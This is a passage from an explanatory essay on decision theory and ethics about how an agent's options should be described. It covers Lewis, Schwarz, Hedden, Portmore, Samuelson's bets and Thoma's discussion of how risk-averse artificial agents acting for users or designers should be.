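Limiting the list to actions the walker is able to perform does not prevent this mistake. If the shrub is a blueberry, she is able to "eat a blueberry". If it is a tutsan, she is able to "eat a tutsan berry" instead, which has a value of -100. Someone who knew the species could draw up a list that would always lead her to the right choice, but making that list requires already knowing which berry it is. The walker does not know which list is hers. If she includes both descriptions because either might be true, her options have values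 of 10, -100 and 0, and she eats the berry because 10 is the highest.

In the eye-closing case, the extra detail is whether you close your eyes intentionally. You can settle that, so it makes sense to include it in the description. In the berry case, the extra detail is the species of the shrub, which the walker cannot settle. The maximality rule treats the two details alike because it compares descriptions only by what they entail.

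Adding a second rule that deletes any description with a presupposed fact is not enough, because the result depends on which rule is applied first. Suppose the walker's credence that the berries are blueberries is 0.99, so that eating one is worth 8.9 and she ought to eat. If she applies the maximality rule first, it removes "eat a berry" because "eat a blueberry" is more specific. The second rule then removes "eat a blueberry", leaving her with "walk on". If she applies the second rule first, it removes "eat a blueberry", and "eat a berry" stays because nothing left on the list entails it.

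### Lewis's definition and the bet on Caesar

In *Causal decision theory* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis defined options in a way that favors detail. On his definition, an agent's options form a *partition*, which is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true, however the world turns out. She can make any one of these propositions true by acting at will, but she cannot in this way make true anything more specific than one of them. Lewis describes the options as "the most detailed specifications of his present action over which he has control".

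In an earlier blog post, *What are our options?*, Schwarz argues that this can't be right. Suppose a woman can raise her hand at will. Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, which she has no control over. By raising her hand, she makes it true that she raises her hand *and* Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more specific than "raise my hand", so on Lewis's definition "raise my hand" is not an option. The same argument applies to "keep my hand down" and to every other fact about the world. All her options would entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. They would not form a partition, because none would cover the possibility that he didn't.

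To see why this matters for a decision, Schwarz puts her in a quiz show where raising her hand is a bet that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Suppose she wins 10 if he did, loses 50 if he didn't, and gets 0 if she keeps her hand down. Her credence that he did is 0.8. Raising her hand is then worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-50) = -2,$$

so she should keep it down. But "raise my hand, Caesar having crossed the Rubicon" is worth 10. On this way of describing her options the bet cannot lose, and she would accept it however doubtful she was about Roman history.

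One might reply that she doesn't make the longer proposition true, because making a conjunction true requires making each part true, and she has no causal influence on the part about Caesar. Schwarz answers that "I raise my hand" is itself equivalent to a conjunction, "I have a hand, and either I have no hand or I raise it". Whether I have a hand is not normally up to me, so by the proposed test I can only make the second part true. Likewise, instead of "I lower my hand", I can only make "I have no hand or I lower it" true. The two propositions I can make true would both hold if I had no hand, so they do not exclude each other, and again there is no partition.

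Decision theory treats logically equivalent propositions alike, so denying that "I raise my hand" is really a conjunction doesn't avoid the problem. The problem also doesn't depend on the word "and". "Eat a blueberry" doesn't contain that word, but it includes a fact outside the walker's control, just as the quiz-show description does.

### The control constraint

Schwarz thinks Lewis's definition goes wrong because it ignores what the agent knows. He proposes that none of an agent's options should entail a fact that is outside her control and that she is not certain of. Her options are then the most specific of the propositions that she can make true and that meet this constraint. This definition applies the control test first and then keeps only the most specific options, which is the safe order.

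For the contestant, the constraint removes the description that mentions Caesar and keeps "raise my hand". For the walker, it removes "eat a blueberry" and keeps "eat a berry". Facts the agent is certain of can stay in the description. If the contestant were certain that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, mentioning him would not change the value of raising her hand. Her options need to cover only the possibilities she has not ruled out.

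An agent can control some facts that the act she is considering does not affect. Suppose my shoelaces are undone, though I am not sure of this, and I can either raise my hand or tie them. Whether they will be undone in a minute is up to me, since I could tie them. So the constraint seems to allow "raise my hand and have undone shoelaces in a minute" as an option, although raising my hand does nothing to my shoelaces.

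Schwarz replies with a longer proposition: either I raise my hand and my shoelaces will be undone, or I tie them and they won't be. Given that they are undone now, this is true whichever I do, so it is outside my control. I am also not certain of it, since for all I know they are already tied. The suspicious description entails this proposition, so the constraint rules out that description after all.

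### Does Lewis's own wording already exclude these cases?

In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz defends Lewis against part of this criticism. Hedden had objected to Lewis that some things a person can do should not count as options, because the person doubts being able to do them. Schwarz replies that Hedden overlooks Lewis's requirement that the options form a partition.

He uses the case of Bob, whose button is in fact a light switch. There are four possibilities:

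| | Button is a light switch | Button is not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses | light goes on | some other result |
| Bob doesn't press | light stays off | nothing happens |

Suppose "turn on the light by pressing the button" is one of Bob's options. His other options must then cover the remaining three cells. A single option covering all three would not be specific enough, because Bob can make it true that he leaves a working light switch unpressed, which is more specific. That must therefore be an option too. Bob cannot bring about either of the two cells left, those in the right-hand column, because the button is a light switch. So no partition of things he can make true includes "turn on the light by pressing the button", and Lewis's definition does not count it as an option.

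But "press the button" fails as well, because Bob can make true the more specific proposition that he presses a working light switch. In fact, no proposition qualifies as an option. Schwarz concludes that the real fault in Lewis's definition is that it often leaves the agent with no options. This partly defends Lewis, since his definition doesn't imply that the contestant should take the bet, but it doesn't imply that she should refuse it either.

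Schwarz also came to think his amendment was too weak, because it seems to allow the proposition that Bob presses the button *if and only if* it is a light switch. Bob can make this proposition true by pressing the button. If there were a prize for pressing all and only the light switches, we might well say that he had made it true deliberately. And the proposition does not entail that the button is a light switch, since it would also be true if the button were something else and he did not press it.

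The walker has a proposition like this too, "eat if and only if these are blueberries". If they are blueberries, she makes it true by eating. This is the botanist's policy, which is worth 5 on the causal formula, while its opposite, "eat if and only if these are not blueberries", is worth -50. These two propositions form a partition as good as "eat" and "don't eat". On this partition she should choose the proposition worth 5, but she does not know whether that means eating or walking on.

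Taken strictly, the constraint is also too strong. "I raise my hand" entails "I raise my hand or Caesar crossed the Rubicon". The contestant is not certain that this disjunction is true, since for all she knows, she will keep her hand down and Caesar stayed in Gaul. But Caesar did cross, so she cannot make the disjunction false. The constraint therefore rules out even "I raise my hand", and the same argument rules out most ordinary acts.

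We could avoid this by applying the constraint only to plain facts, such as the species of a berry, and not to propositions that mix facts with acts. But Schwarz's treatment of the shoelaces relies on a mixed proposition. And "eat if and only if these are blueberries" satisfies the constraint only if we exempt mixed propositions. The constraint gives the right answer about blueberries and Caesar, but we still have to specify which facts it applies to.

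### "A or B" as an option

The maximality rule also removes either-or descriptions, because doing *A* entails doing "*A* or *B*". Whether this matters depends on which formula the agent uses.

In evidential theory it usually makes none. If *A* and *B* exclude each other, the cases in which she does "*A* or *B*" divide into those in which she does *A* and those in which she does *B*. Write *w* for her credence that she does *A*, given that she does one of them. Then

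$$EU(A \text{ or } B) = w\,EU(A) + (1-w)\,EU(B).$$

This is an average, so it cannot be higher than both of the numbers it averages. If *A* is worth 4 and *B* is worth 6, "*A* or *B*" is worth something between 4 and 6, and the agent does at least as well by choosing *B*. Keeping or removing "*A* or *B*" therefore does no harm.

But this holds only if both *A* and *B* are available. "Close your eyes" scored 8, a weighted average of 10 for closing them unintentionally and -10 for closing them intentionally. It ranked highest because closing them unintentionally was not an available option. "Eat a berry" is likewise an average over the two species, and deleting it is harmful because the walker cannot choose between them.

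In causal theory, an either-or option can have a higher value than either of its parts. Schwarz credits this result to the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, who argued in 1983 that in evidential theory an either-or option can have the highest value only if all its parts do, but that this isn't so in causal theory. The theories differ here because they use different kinds of supposition. To find the causal value of "*A* or *B*", the agent has to ask which she would do if she did one of them, and the answer can vary from state to state.

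Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two buttons, *A* and *B*. The agent thinks each button is equally likely to be the right one, and she can take a sure 7 instead of pressing either. Whoever hid the prize knew her habits and put it behind the button she would press if she pressed one, though she does not know which button that is. So if she were to press *A* or *B*, she would press the one that pays.

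| | Prize behind A (0.5) | Prize behind B (0.5) | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Press B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press A or B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the sure 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The third row takes the better number from each column, which is a mistake by causal theory's own standards. She has to press a particular button, and pressing either one is worth only 5, so she should take the 7. The error can also make the score too low. If the prize were always behind the button she would *not* press, "press *A* or *B*" would score 0, less than either button is worth.

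Evidential theorists would disagree that the 7 is best. For them, pressing *A* would be good evidence that the prize is behind *A*, and likewise for *B*, so each button is worth 10 and they would press one. But "press *A* or *B*" is also worth 10, which is no more than either button on its own.

In this example the maximality rule helps the causal theorist, because it removes the entry with the inflated score. In Sobel's own example, which Mullen quotes and works through, the rule removes an entry whose high score is correct. An agent has to make two pulls in a row, each on lever *a* or lever *b*. She thinks it equally likely that each pull of *b* pays $3 and *a* pays nothing, or that each pull of *a* pays $2 and *b* pays nothing. Pulling *b* first disables *a*, so she would then have to pull *b* again.

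Treating dollars as utilities, the causal values of the fully specified courses of action are

$$a \text{ then } a: \quad 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2,$$

$$a \text{ then } b: \quad 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5,$$

$$b \text{ then } b: \quad 0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 3.$$

If these are her only options, she should pull *b* twice. But she can also pull *a* and leave the second pull open. The first pull will show her which arrangement she is in, because *a* either pays $2 or pays nothing, and she is sure that she would then pull the better lever. In the first arrangement she gets nothing and then $3, and in the second she gets $2 twice, so this is worth

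$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3.5.$$

The maximality rule deletes "pull *a* first" because "pull *a*, then *b*" entails it. As a result, the agent loses half a dollar on average. Sobel objected that the rule closes off future choices that it would be rational to leave open.

"Pull *a* first" is in effect an either-or option, and it scores higher than either of its parts, just as "press *A* or *B*" did. The high score is right here because she can put off choosing the second pull until she knows more. The agent with the buttons learns nothing before she has to press one.

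Evidential theory also goes wrong here if it uses only the most specific descriptions. Suppose she fully expects to leave the second pull open and follow the evidence. Her pulling *a* twice would then be a sign that *a* pays, so "*a* then *a*" scores 4. "*a* then *b*" scores 3, and "pull *a* first" scores the average, 3.5. The maximality rule removes "pull *a* first", which leaves "*a* then *a*" with the highest score. But if she committed to pulling *a* twice before seeing what the first pull paid, she could expect only $2.

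## Single acts, courses of action and bundles of bets

The agent with the two levers got different advice depending on whether her options covered one pull or both. Descriptions of an action can differ in how much time they cover as well as in how much detail they give. "Accept the job" and "accept the job, move to Leeds and stay for ten years" may both describe what someone begins this morning, but the second includes later choices that she may doubt she will make.

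### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the standard example in 1986, adapting a case that Holly Smith (then writing as Holly Goldman) had published in 1978. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reviewer and gets a second-rate job. If she accepts but doesn't write it, the student gets no job.

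Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and -10. The professor is able to write the review, but she knows her own habits and thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that she would write it after accepting. Accepting is then worth

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-10) = -6,$$

so she should decline. But the best course of action open to her is to accept and write, which is worth 10, and she can't do that without accepting.

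The gap between 10 and -6 is the same kind of overstatement as in the blueberry case, with "I will write the review" as the added fact: 0.8 × 20 = 16. But the walker never has any control over the shrub's species, whereas the professor will later be able to control whether she writes the review, even if she can't yet do so, or not reliably.

The example also challenges a principle about "ought". If someone ought to do both *A* and *B*, it seems that she ought to do *A*. So if the professor ought to accept and write, she ought to accept, and yet she ought to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two main sides in this debate can agree about what she is able to do but disagree about which of those things are relevant options. Most participants also simplify the case by assuming that she definitely would not write the review, and they ask what she ought to do in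 light of all the facts, including any she doesn't know.

### What she could do and what she would do

*Possibilists*, who include Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, think the professor ought to accept. They hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life. This view preserves the principle about "ought" and stops people from escaping obligations by being unreliable. If the professor may decline because she would let the student down, her laziness excuses her from an obligation that a conscientious colleague would have.

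The argument is stronger when the agent is disposed to do something worse. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. If we treat his future behaviour as fixed, he ought to kill one person today. Possibilists find it absurd that someone could be obliged to kill because he is disposed to murder.

One objection to possibilism is that a professor who follows its advice brings about the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that she has a second, conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the review. Similarly, they say a friend who knows her habits can be right to tell her to decline. Feldman compares the friend to someone directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though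 that is what he ought to do.

This is a good account of the friend, who is choosing words for their effect, but it is less helpful to the professor, who needs to know how to answer the student. Christopher Woodard's example of a nervous flyer raises the same difficulty without involving anyone else's interests. The flyer would benefit from a trip, but if she bought a ticket she would never board the plane. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket anyway.

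*Actualists* think the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Jackson and Pargetter add that what she ought to do depends on which options we are comparing. If the options are accepting and declining, she ought to decline. If they are the three complete courses of action, she ought to accept and write the review. Jackson and Pargetter therefore reject the principle about "ought". They deny that these two obligations force her to do something wrong, because if she did accept and write the review, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, and so she would have had no obligation to decline.

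On this view, an act can come out best merely because we compared it with the wrong thing. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, listed from best to worst, and that if he didn't gamble he would kill someone. If the options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", he ought to gamble. Yet he could go to work, which is better. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that he ought to go to work if all three options are on the list, but the man still needs to know which list to use.

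Douglas Portmore's view, *securitism*, limits an agent's options to what she can secure now. Roughly, a course of action is an option if an intention she could form now, along with attitudes it would be permissible for her to have, would result in her carrying it out. She doesn't need to be able to plan every step. For example, a new graduate student may be able to secure a doctorate even though she can't yet intend to write about ideas she hasn't come across.

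Securitism implies different verdicts in two versions of the professor's case. In one, no decision she could make today would get the review written. She would accept in good faith and then procrastinate, so she ought to decline. In the other, if she accepted, she would be lying, because she has already decided not to write the review. But if she decided today to accept and write it, she would do both, so she ought to do both.

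An actualist who looks only at what would happen if she accepted will tell her to decline in both versions. This seems wrong in the second, where the bad outcome depends on an intention that she could change on the spot. A possibilist will tell her to accept in both, which seems wrong in the first. A securitist will tell her to decline in the first and accept in the second, which is the most sensible pair of answers for someone who has to choose now.

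Securitism still has some of actualism's problems. If nothing the murderer could resolve today would stop him tomorrow, securitists too have to say that he ought to kill someone today. Jacob Ross raises a further problem with a case in which kidnappers are going to corrupt Sally's excellent character. By forming an intention now, she can at best ensure that in five years she kills one person rather than two. When the day comes, though, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. Portmore's view implies that she is now obligated to kill one person on that day, and that when it arrives she will be obligated not to.

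One response is to separate two meanings of "ought". Travis Timmerman defends a mixed view, *hybridism*, on which there is a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account. In this sense, a person sometimes ought to do something wrong now because it will prevent her from doing something worse later. Decision theory needs this kind of "ought", since the professor's doubts about herself are among the credences she uses to calculate expected utility.

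### Act versions and maximalism

This debate grew out of an argument about whether utilitarianism is consistent. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda considered the principle that a person ought to do an act if and only if it would have better consequences than any other act available to her. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do on a warm morning is to open the window and shut the door. Then he ought to do both, and if he ought to do both, he ought to do each. Castañeda argued that each act must then have better consequences than the other, which is impossible.

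Lars Bergström replied that these are not alternatives, since the teacher can do both. He had already argued in 1966 that two acts are alternatives only if they are incompatible. This requirement resolves Castañeda's example but doesn't determine which incompatible acts to compare. "Gamble" and "don't gamble" are incompatible, and so are "go to work", "gamble" and "kill someone", but the two lists lead to different recommendations.

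Philosophers now call this the *problem of act versions*. *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* explains that some acts are versions of others, and that a version can have different consequences from the original. In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, Portmore (2016) gives the example of baking a pumpkin pie, which is one version of baking a pie. Suppose a pumpkin pie would be the best thing for a man to bake, but if he baked a pie, it would be a pecan pie, and his guest is allergic to nuts. If we judge each act by its own consequences, he is permitted to bake a pumpkin pie but not to bake a pie.

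That can't be right, because he can't do the first without doing the second. Campbell Brown describes the general problem in *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017). Plausibly, anything implied by a permissible act is also permissible. But the property that a moral theory uses to pick out permissible acts, such as having the best consequences, may belong to an act without belonging to everything the act implies. The problem can also arise for Kantians, who ask whether an act conforms to a principle that everyone could follow.

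*Maximalism* avoids this problem by applying the theory's test only to maximally specific options, those that no other option entails. A less specific option is permissible if a permissible maximally specific option entails it. The man may therefore bake a pie, because baking a pumpkin pie is permissible and involves baking a pie. Brown argues that attending to the logical structure of acts makes maximalism easier to defend, and Portmore defends it at length in *Opting for the Best* (2019).

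Holly Smith had earlier given a good reason to prefer specific options, using the example of a driver in much the same position as Nim. The driver is going to change lanes, so it seems she should accelerate. She is also not going to accelerate, so it seems she should stay in her lane. If she does both, she hits the truck in front. Smith concluded that we should assess everything the driver does at one time together, instead of treating part of it as fixed.

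Maximalism resembles the maximality rule in decision theory, but it keeps "bake a pie" on the list of options and changes only how we decide whether baking a pie is permissible. Schwarz notes that some arguments for and against a maximality condition in ethics don't carry over to decision theory, partly because the moral debate is mostly about what people ought to do given all the facts. For someone who has all the facts, extra detail does no harm, but the walker at the shrub has to choose without them.

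Ethicists also disagree about maximalism, and *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* argues that it sometimes gives the wrong prescriptions. Maximalism alone also doesn't settle what the professor should do, because possibilists and securitists can both be maximalists. They disagree only about how much of the future an option can include. A possibilist will say that "accept and write" is one of her maximally specific options, so accepting is permissible. A securitist will say that if no present intention would get the review written, every maximally specific option that begins with accepting ends without a review.

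### Hedden's answer to Chisholm's paradox

Hedden treats the professor's problem as a version of a paradox that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Applied to the review, it consists of four plausible claims:

- The professor ought to write the review.
- It ought to be the case that if she writes it, she accepts the request.
- If she believes that she won't write it, she ought not to accept.
- She believes that she won't write it.

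The first two imply that she ought to accept, and the last two imply that she ought not to. Standard logics of obligation don't allow both.

Hedden solves this by treating only the decisions the reviewer can make now as options. Writing the review is not a decision she can make now, so the first claim is false. The second is also false, because making that conditional true is not one of her options either. She can decide to decline, to accept and leave the writing for later, or to accept and not write. Given her beliefs, deciding to decline is best, and no other obligation conflicts with it.

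Could she decide to accept *and* write? Hedden cites Michael Bratman's view that people cannot make a decision that they believe would be ineffective. But even if she can make this decision, its value depends on whether it would work. If the chance of a review stays at 0.2, the decision is worth -6, like any other way of accepting. If deciding now to set aside Thursday morning would raise the chance to 0.7, it is worth

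$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4,$$

and she ought to make it. This is close to securitism, except that Hedden's answer depends on what she believes her decision would achieve, whereas Portmore's depends on what it would in fact achieve.

Jackson and Pargetter defend their view by saying that the professor can meet all her obligations, because if she accepted and wrote, it would be false that she won't write. Hedden replies that this defence works only if her obligations depend on what she will do. If they depend on what she believes, nothing she does next week can change her present belief that she won't write.

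Hedden answers the objection that he excuses her too easily by saying that we can criticise her for something other than declining. If she is weak-willed, her fault may be that she can't control what she does later. If past weakness gave her good reason to doubt herself, her fault may be that earlier weakness. If she has no evidence for her doubts, she is forming beliefs badly. But if she has good evidence that is misleading through no fault of hers, she may miss the best outcome without being irrational.

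Hedden concludes from this view that we can judge only individual decisions, not sequences of them, as rational or irrational. Philosophers often argue that certain preferences are irrational because someone who had them would make a series of choices that left her worse off. Hedden rejects these arguments on the grounds that nobody decides on the whole series at once, but sometimes a person can.

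### Samuelson's hundred bets

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet with equal chances of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

It is easy to see why he liked the bundle. Each bet has an average gain of $50 and a standard deviation of $150, because each result is $150 away from the average. For a hundred independent bets, the average gain is

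$$100 \times 50 = 5{,}000$$

dollars, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100} \times 150 = 1{,}500$$

dollars. He loses money overall only if he wins 33 bets or fewer, since 33 wins leave him $100 down and 34 leave him $200 up. The chance of this is about 0.04%, compared with 50% for a single bet.

Samuelson thought the colleague was being inconsistent. Suppose that he would refuse a single bet whatever his wealth, within the range that a hundred bets could produce. Now imagine that he has played 99 of them. However much he has won or lost, he would rather not play the last one, so 99 bets are better than a hundred. By the same reasoning 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. If *u* is his utility for wealth and *W* with a number is his wealth after that many bets, then

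$$E[u(W_{100})] < E[u(W_{99})] < \dots < E[u(W_1)] < u(W_0),$$

where *E* stands for the average over the possible results. An agent who maximises expected utility and always refuses one bet must therefore refuse a hundred. Adding bets does not make the risk disappear, because the possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. It only makes a loss very unlikely.

The argument depends on the assumption about wealth, which is stronger than it looks. Suppose that the colleague values each extra $100 no more than the one before, and call the value of the $100 he would lose on the first bet 1. He refuses, so the next $200 must be worth less than 1 to him, and the second half of it less than 1/2. If he would also refuse when he was $200 richer, the $200 after that must be worth less than 1/2. Continuing in this way, all the money he could ever win is worth less than

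$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 2.$$

But he would also refuse if he were $100 poorer, so losing a second $100 would lower his utility by more than 1, and losing $200 would lower it by more than 2. He would therefore have to refuse an even bet between losing $200 and winning a billion dollars, which few people would do.

Without the assumption, the colleague can be consistent. Suppose he gives each dollar above his present wealth a weight of 1 and each dollar below it a weight of 2.5. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 - 0.5 × 250 = -25, so he refuses it. The hundred bets are worth almost 5,000, because he is very unlikely to end up below his present wealth. Samuelson's argument does not apply to him, because he would take a single bet once he was $100 ahead.

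He does need to be able to accept the hundred bets as a package. If someone offers them one at a time, and he judges each as if it were the only one, measuring gains and losses from what he has at the time, he will refuse every one. He is then in the professor's position, because playing all hundred is worth a great deal to him but he can't count on himself to do it.

### One decision or all the copies

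Designers of artificial agents often choose the whole series at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a machine such as a self-driving car makes its decisions, and calls this the *moral proxy problem*. The machine might act for its user, who would otherwise have made a single decision, or for a designer or regulator, who can decide how thousands of copies behave. Thoma argues that the answer affects how much risk the machine should take.

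Designers usually start with an objective function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the machine's goals, and program or train the machine to maximise the average score. This makes the machine *risk neutral*: it ignores how widely the possible scores are spread around the average. Many people care about this spread, and Thoma thinks they can do so without being irrational or immoral.

In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre chooses the second because the team would save 1.5 people there on average. Thoma expects many human coordinators would choose the first, and sees nothing wrong with that.

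Compared with choosing the first accident, choosing the second saves two more people half the time and one fewer the other half. This is the colleague's bet, with one life in place of each $100. Over a hundred independent rescues, always choosing the second accident saves 150 people on average instead of 100. It saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer, which again has a chance of about 0.04%. Thoma concludes that always choosing the first accident would be unreasonably cautious from the designer's point of view.

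Thoma points out that the coordinator, who faces one rescue, and the designer, who faces a hundred, are different people with different decisions, so neither is inconsistent in the way Samuelson alleged. In the abstract for a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma adds that when people's attitudes to small and large gambles do conflict, expected utility theory doesn't determine which attitude they should change.

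The number of copies needed to justify the risk depends on the odds. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving three people, an average of slightly more than one person saved per rescue. Over a hundred rescues, the risky policy would then save fewer people than the safe one about 46% of the time. Reducing that figure to 1% would take roughly 27,000 independent rescues, so a designer with a few hundred machines could still reasonably prefer the safe policy.

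Thoma suggests that when machines act for their users, users might set the level of risk themselves. If a designer doesn't know what a user would want, one attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. But cautious settings will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall than risk-neutral ones, while risk-neutral settings make users live with choices they would have rejected. Thoma doesn't say which is better in general. The case for letting users decide seems weaker when other people bear the risk. In Thoma's driving example, the user is safe whether the car stays in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or changes lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car.

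These examples assume that the copies don't affect one another, but cars on a road do. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (LSE, 2021), Thoma explains that someone choosing for one car has to treat the behaviour of all the others as fixed, while someone choosing for all of them can ask which driving styles would be safest together.

The examples also assume that the results are independent. This may not be true for copies of a single program, since an error in how it estimates risks would affect every copy. In the extreme case, one unknown fact determines whether the hundred rescues at the second accident all succeed or all fail. Always choosing that accident would still save 150 people on average, but with equal chances of saving 300 and saving nobody, so the designer would face a single bet a hundred times larger than the coordinator's.

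## Limiting options to what the agent controls

Hedden solved the professor's problem by counting only her present decisions as options. His general argument for this view starts with a hiker called Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She could ford it, go upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. She is able to ford it, and fording it has the highest expected utility because she could then carry on without a detour. But the water is fast and mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts she can get across.

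As Hedden uses the phrase, "ford the creek" entails reaching the other side, so it presupposes that Jane succeeds, just as "go to the movie" presupposed that the buses were running. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 0 and drowning -50, and that she gives herself a 0.7 chance of getting across and a 0.3 chance of drowning. "Ford the creek" then scores 10, but walking into the water is worth

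$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-50) = -8,$$

so she would do better to turn back.

### Hedden's three requirements

Hedden is interested in the sense of "ought" that depends on what the agent believes. If your friend has a headache and you give her pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers, you do what you ought to do in this sense, even if the pills are really rat poison. For this kind of "ought", he argues, an option must meet three requirements:

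- The agent can do it.
- The agent believes that she can do it.
- It is also an option for anyone else with the same beliefs and desires.

To support the requirement about beliefs and desires, Hedden imagines Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane and faces her own creek but can't ford it. If fording were an option only for Jane, Jane ought to ford the creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, though neither could tell which of the two she was. If both went home, we would have to criticise Jane and approve of Twin Jane for making the same choice in the same state of mind.

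The obvious definitions of an option each fail at least one requirement:

| Options are the things an agent... | Problem |
|---|---|
| can do | Fording is an option for Jane, who doubts that she can do it, but not for Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs. |
| believes she can do | A hiker who wrongly thinks she can ford the creek ought to do something impossible. |
| knows she can do | Two equally confident hikers have different options if only one of them is right. |

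Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. Twin Jane can't ford her creek, but she can decide to. Options of this kind meet all three requirements if the decisions a person can make depend only on her own mind, and he thinks any attractive theory of decisions implies this. One example is Bratman's theory, which rules out only decisions that the person believes would be ineffective.

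A puzzle by Gregory Kavka supports Bratman's view. Someone offers you a large sum for deciding now to drink a toxin in an hour, which would make you briefly ill. You get the money whether or not you then drink. You want the money, but you expect to change your mind before drinking, so it seems you can't make the decision. Other theories add that what a person can decide also depends on her desires and aversions, which are part of her mind too. For example, she might find murder so repellent that she can't decide to commit it.

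### Demons, angels and sudden death

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who watches someone's brain and steps in if she is about to make a certain decision. She can't make that decision, for a reason outside her mind. Hedden replied that such a person has lost the capacity that makes her subject to any rational requirements, so there is nothing she ought to do.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, responds with a case that replaces the demon with a guardian angel. A man with some savings seems able to decide to invest them, to buy a dozen lottery tickets, or to jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, the angel would stop him from deciding to jump but doesn't care about his finances. He buys the tickets. We can surely still criticise him for not investing, so he is still subject to the demands of rationality even though the angel has removed one of his options.

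Hedden later limited his reply to cases where the demon blocks the option that looks best. Koon therefore replaces the angel with an imp who would stop the man from investing. Choosing the woodchipper over the lottery tickets would still be irrational.

Koon also has an argument that doesn't involve demons. For any agent at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who dies an instant later, perhaps because a bus she hasn't seen hits her. Making a decision takes time, so this duplicate can't make one. If an option must be something the agent can do, the duplicate has no options. But if people in the same mental state always have the same options, the original agent has none either. The same reasoning applies to anyone at any time, so nobody would ever have any options.

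One of the two requirements must be dropped, and Koon keeps the one about ability, because without it we might all be at fault for failing to end war immediately. He proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements an agent can consciously control, with one entry for each muscle or mental faculty. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot is therefore a different option from setting off with the right. Moving a hand six micrometres rather than seven does not count as a different option, because nobody has such fine control.

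These options exclude one another and are as detailed as the agent's control allows. But a muscle can fail to contract, so "contract this muscle" has the same defect as "raise my arms". Koon accepts that agents can be wrong about their options and argues that small movements are about as safe in this respect as decisions. This is reasonable when failure is very unlikely or harmless, but the calculation still omits the risk of failure.

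### As much as she can of the best option

Mullen avoids the conflict by giving up the claim that an option must be something the agent can do. He keeps the separate claim that an agent ought to do only what she can do.

Mullen counts an action as an option only if the agent is certain she can do it. To see why, suppose you can choose one of two levers, each of which pays $100 if pulled. Lever *a* always works, but you think there is an even chance that lever *b* has jammed. "Pull *a*" and "pull *b*" both score 100, yet you should clearly choose *a*. The same is true even if the chance of a jam is only 1%. Mullen argues separately that these actions have to be decisions.

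An agent can be certain she can do something and be wrong, so Mullen also changes the rule for choosing. Under the new rule, an agent ought to do *as much as she can* of the best option. Barry, for example, is certain he can pull any one of three levers, and lever *a* pays the most. But a demon will strike him down just before he succeeds in pulling it. Barry ought to try to pull lever *a*, since trying is the part of pulling it that he can do. If he could only decide to pull it, he ought to decide to pull it. If he couldn't even decide, there would be nothing he ought to do.

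This solves the problem of Koon's dying duplicate. She has the same options as anyone else in her mental state, but there is nothing she ought to do. What someone ought to do still depends partly on the world outside their mind, but it no longer follows that nobody has any options.

The imp is a harder case. If the man can't even decide to invest, Mullen's rule implies that there is nothing he ought to do, so it gives no reason to condemn the woodchipper. We could add that he ought to do the best of what remains. But suppose he freely buys the lottery tickets, believing that he could have invested. The amended rule implies that he did what he ought to have done, although he passed up what he took to be a better option. Koon's own view has the same consequence, which he calls unhappy.

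### Objections to decisions and tryings

Pollock thinks it is a mistake to evaluate decisions in place of actions, because a decision can have effects that the action does not. In his example, deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry and make him feel guilty. Running might do neither, since his wife might get excited about the campaign and he might see that running was right.

Hedden counts the same feature as an advantage. In his example, you would like to skip church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay home and spares those who oversleep. Suppose staying home is worth 5, the punishment -100 and going to church 0, and you think there is only a 4% chance that your staying home would result from a decision. "Stay home" then scores

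$$5 + 0.04 \times (-100) = 1,$$

which beats going to church. But "decide to stay home" scores -95, and that is the number you need, because you can't choose to oversleep by accident.

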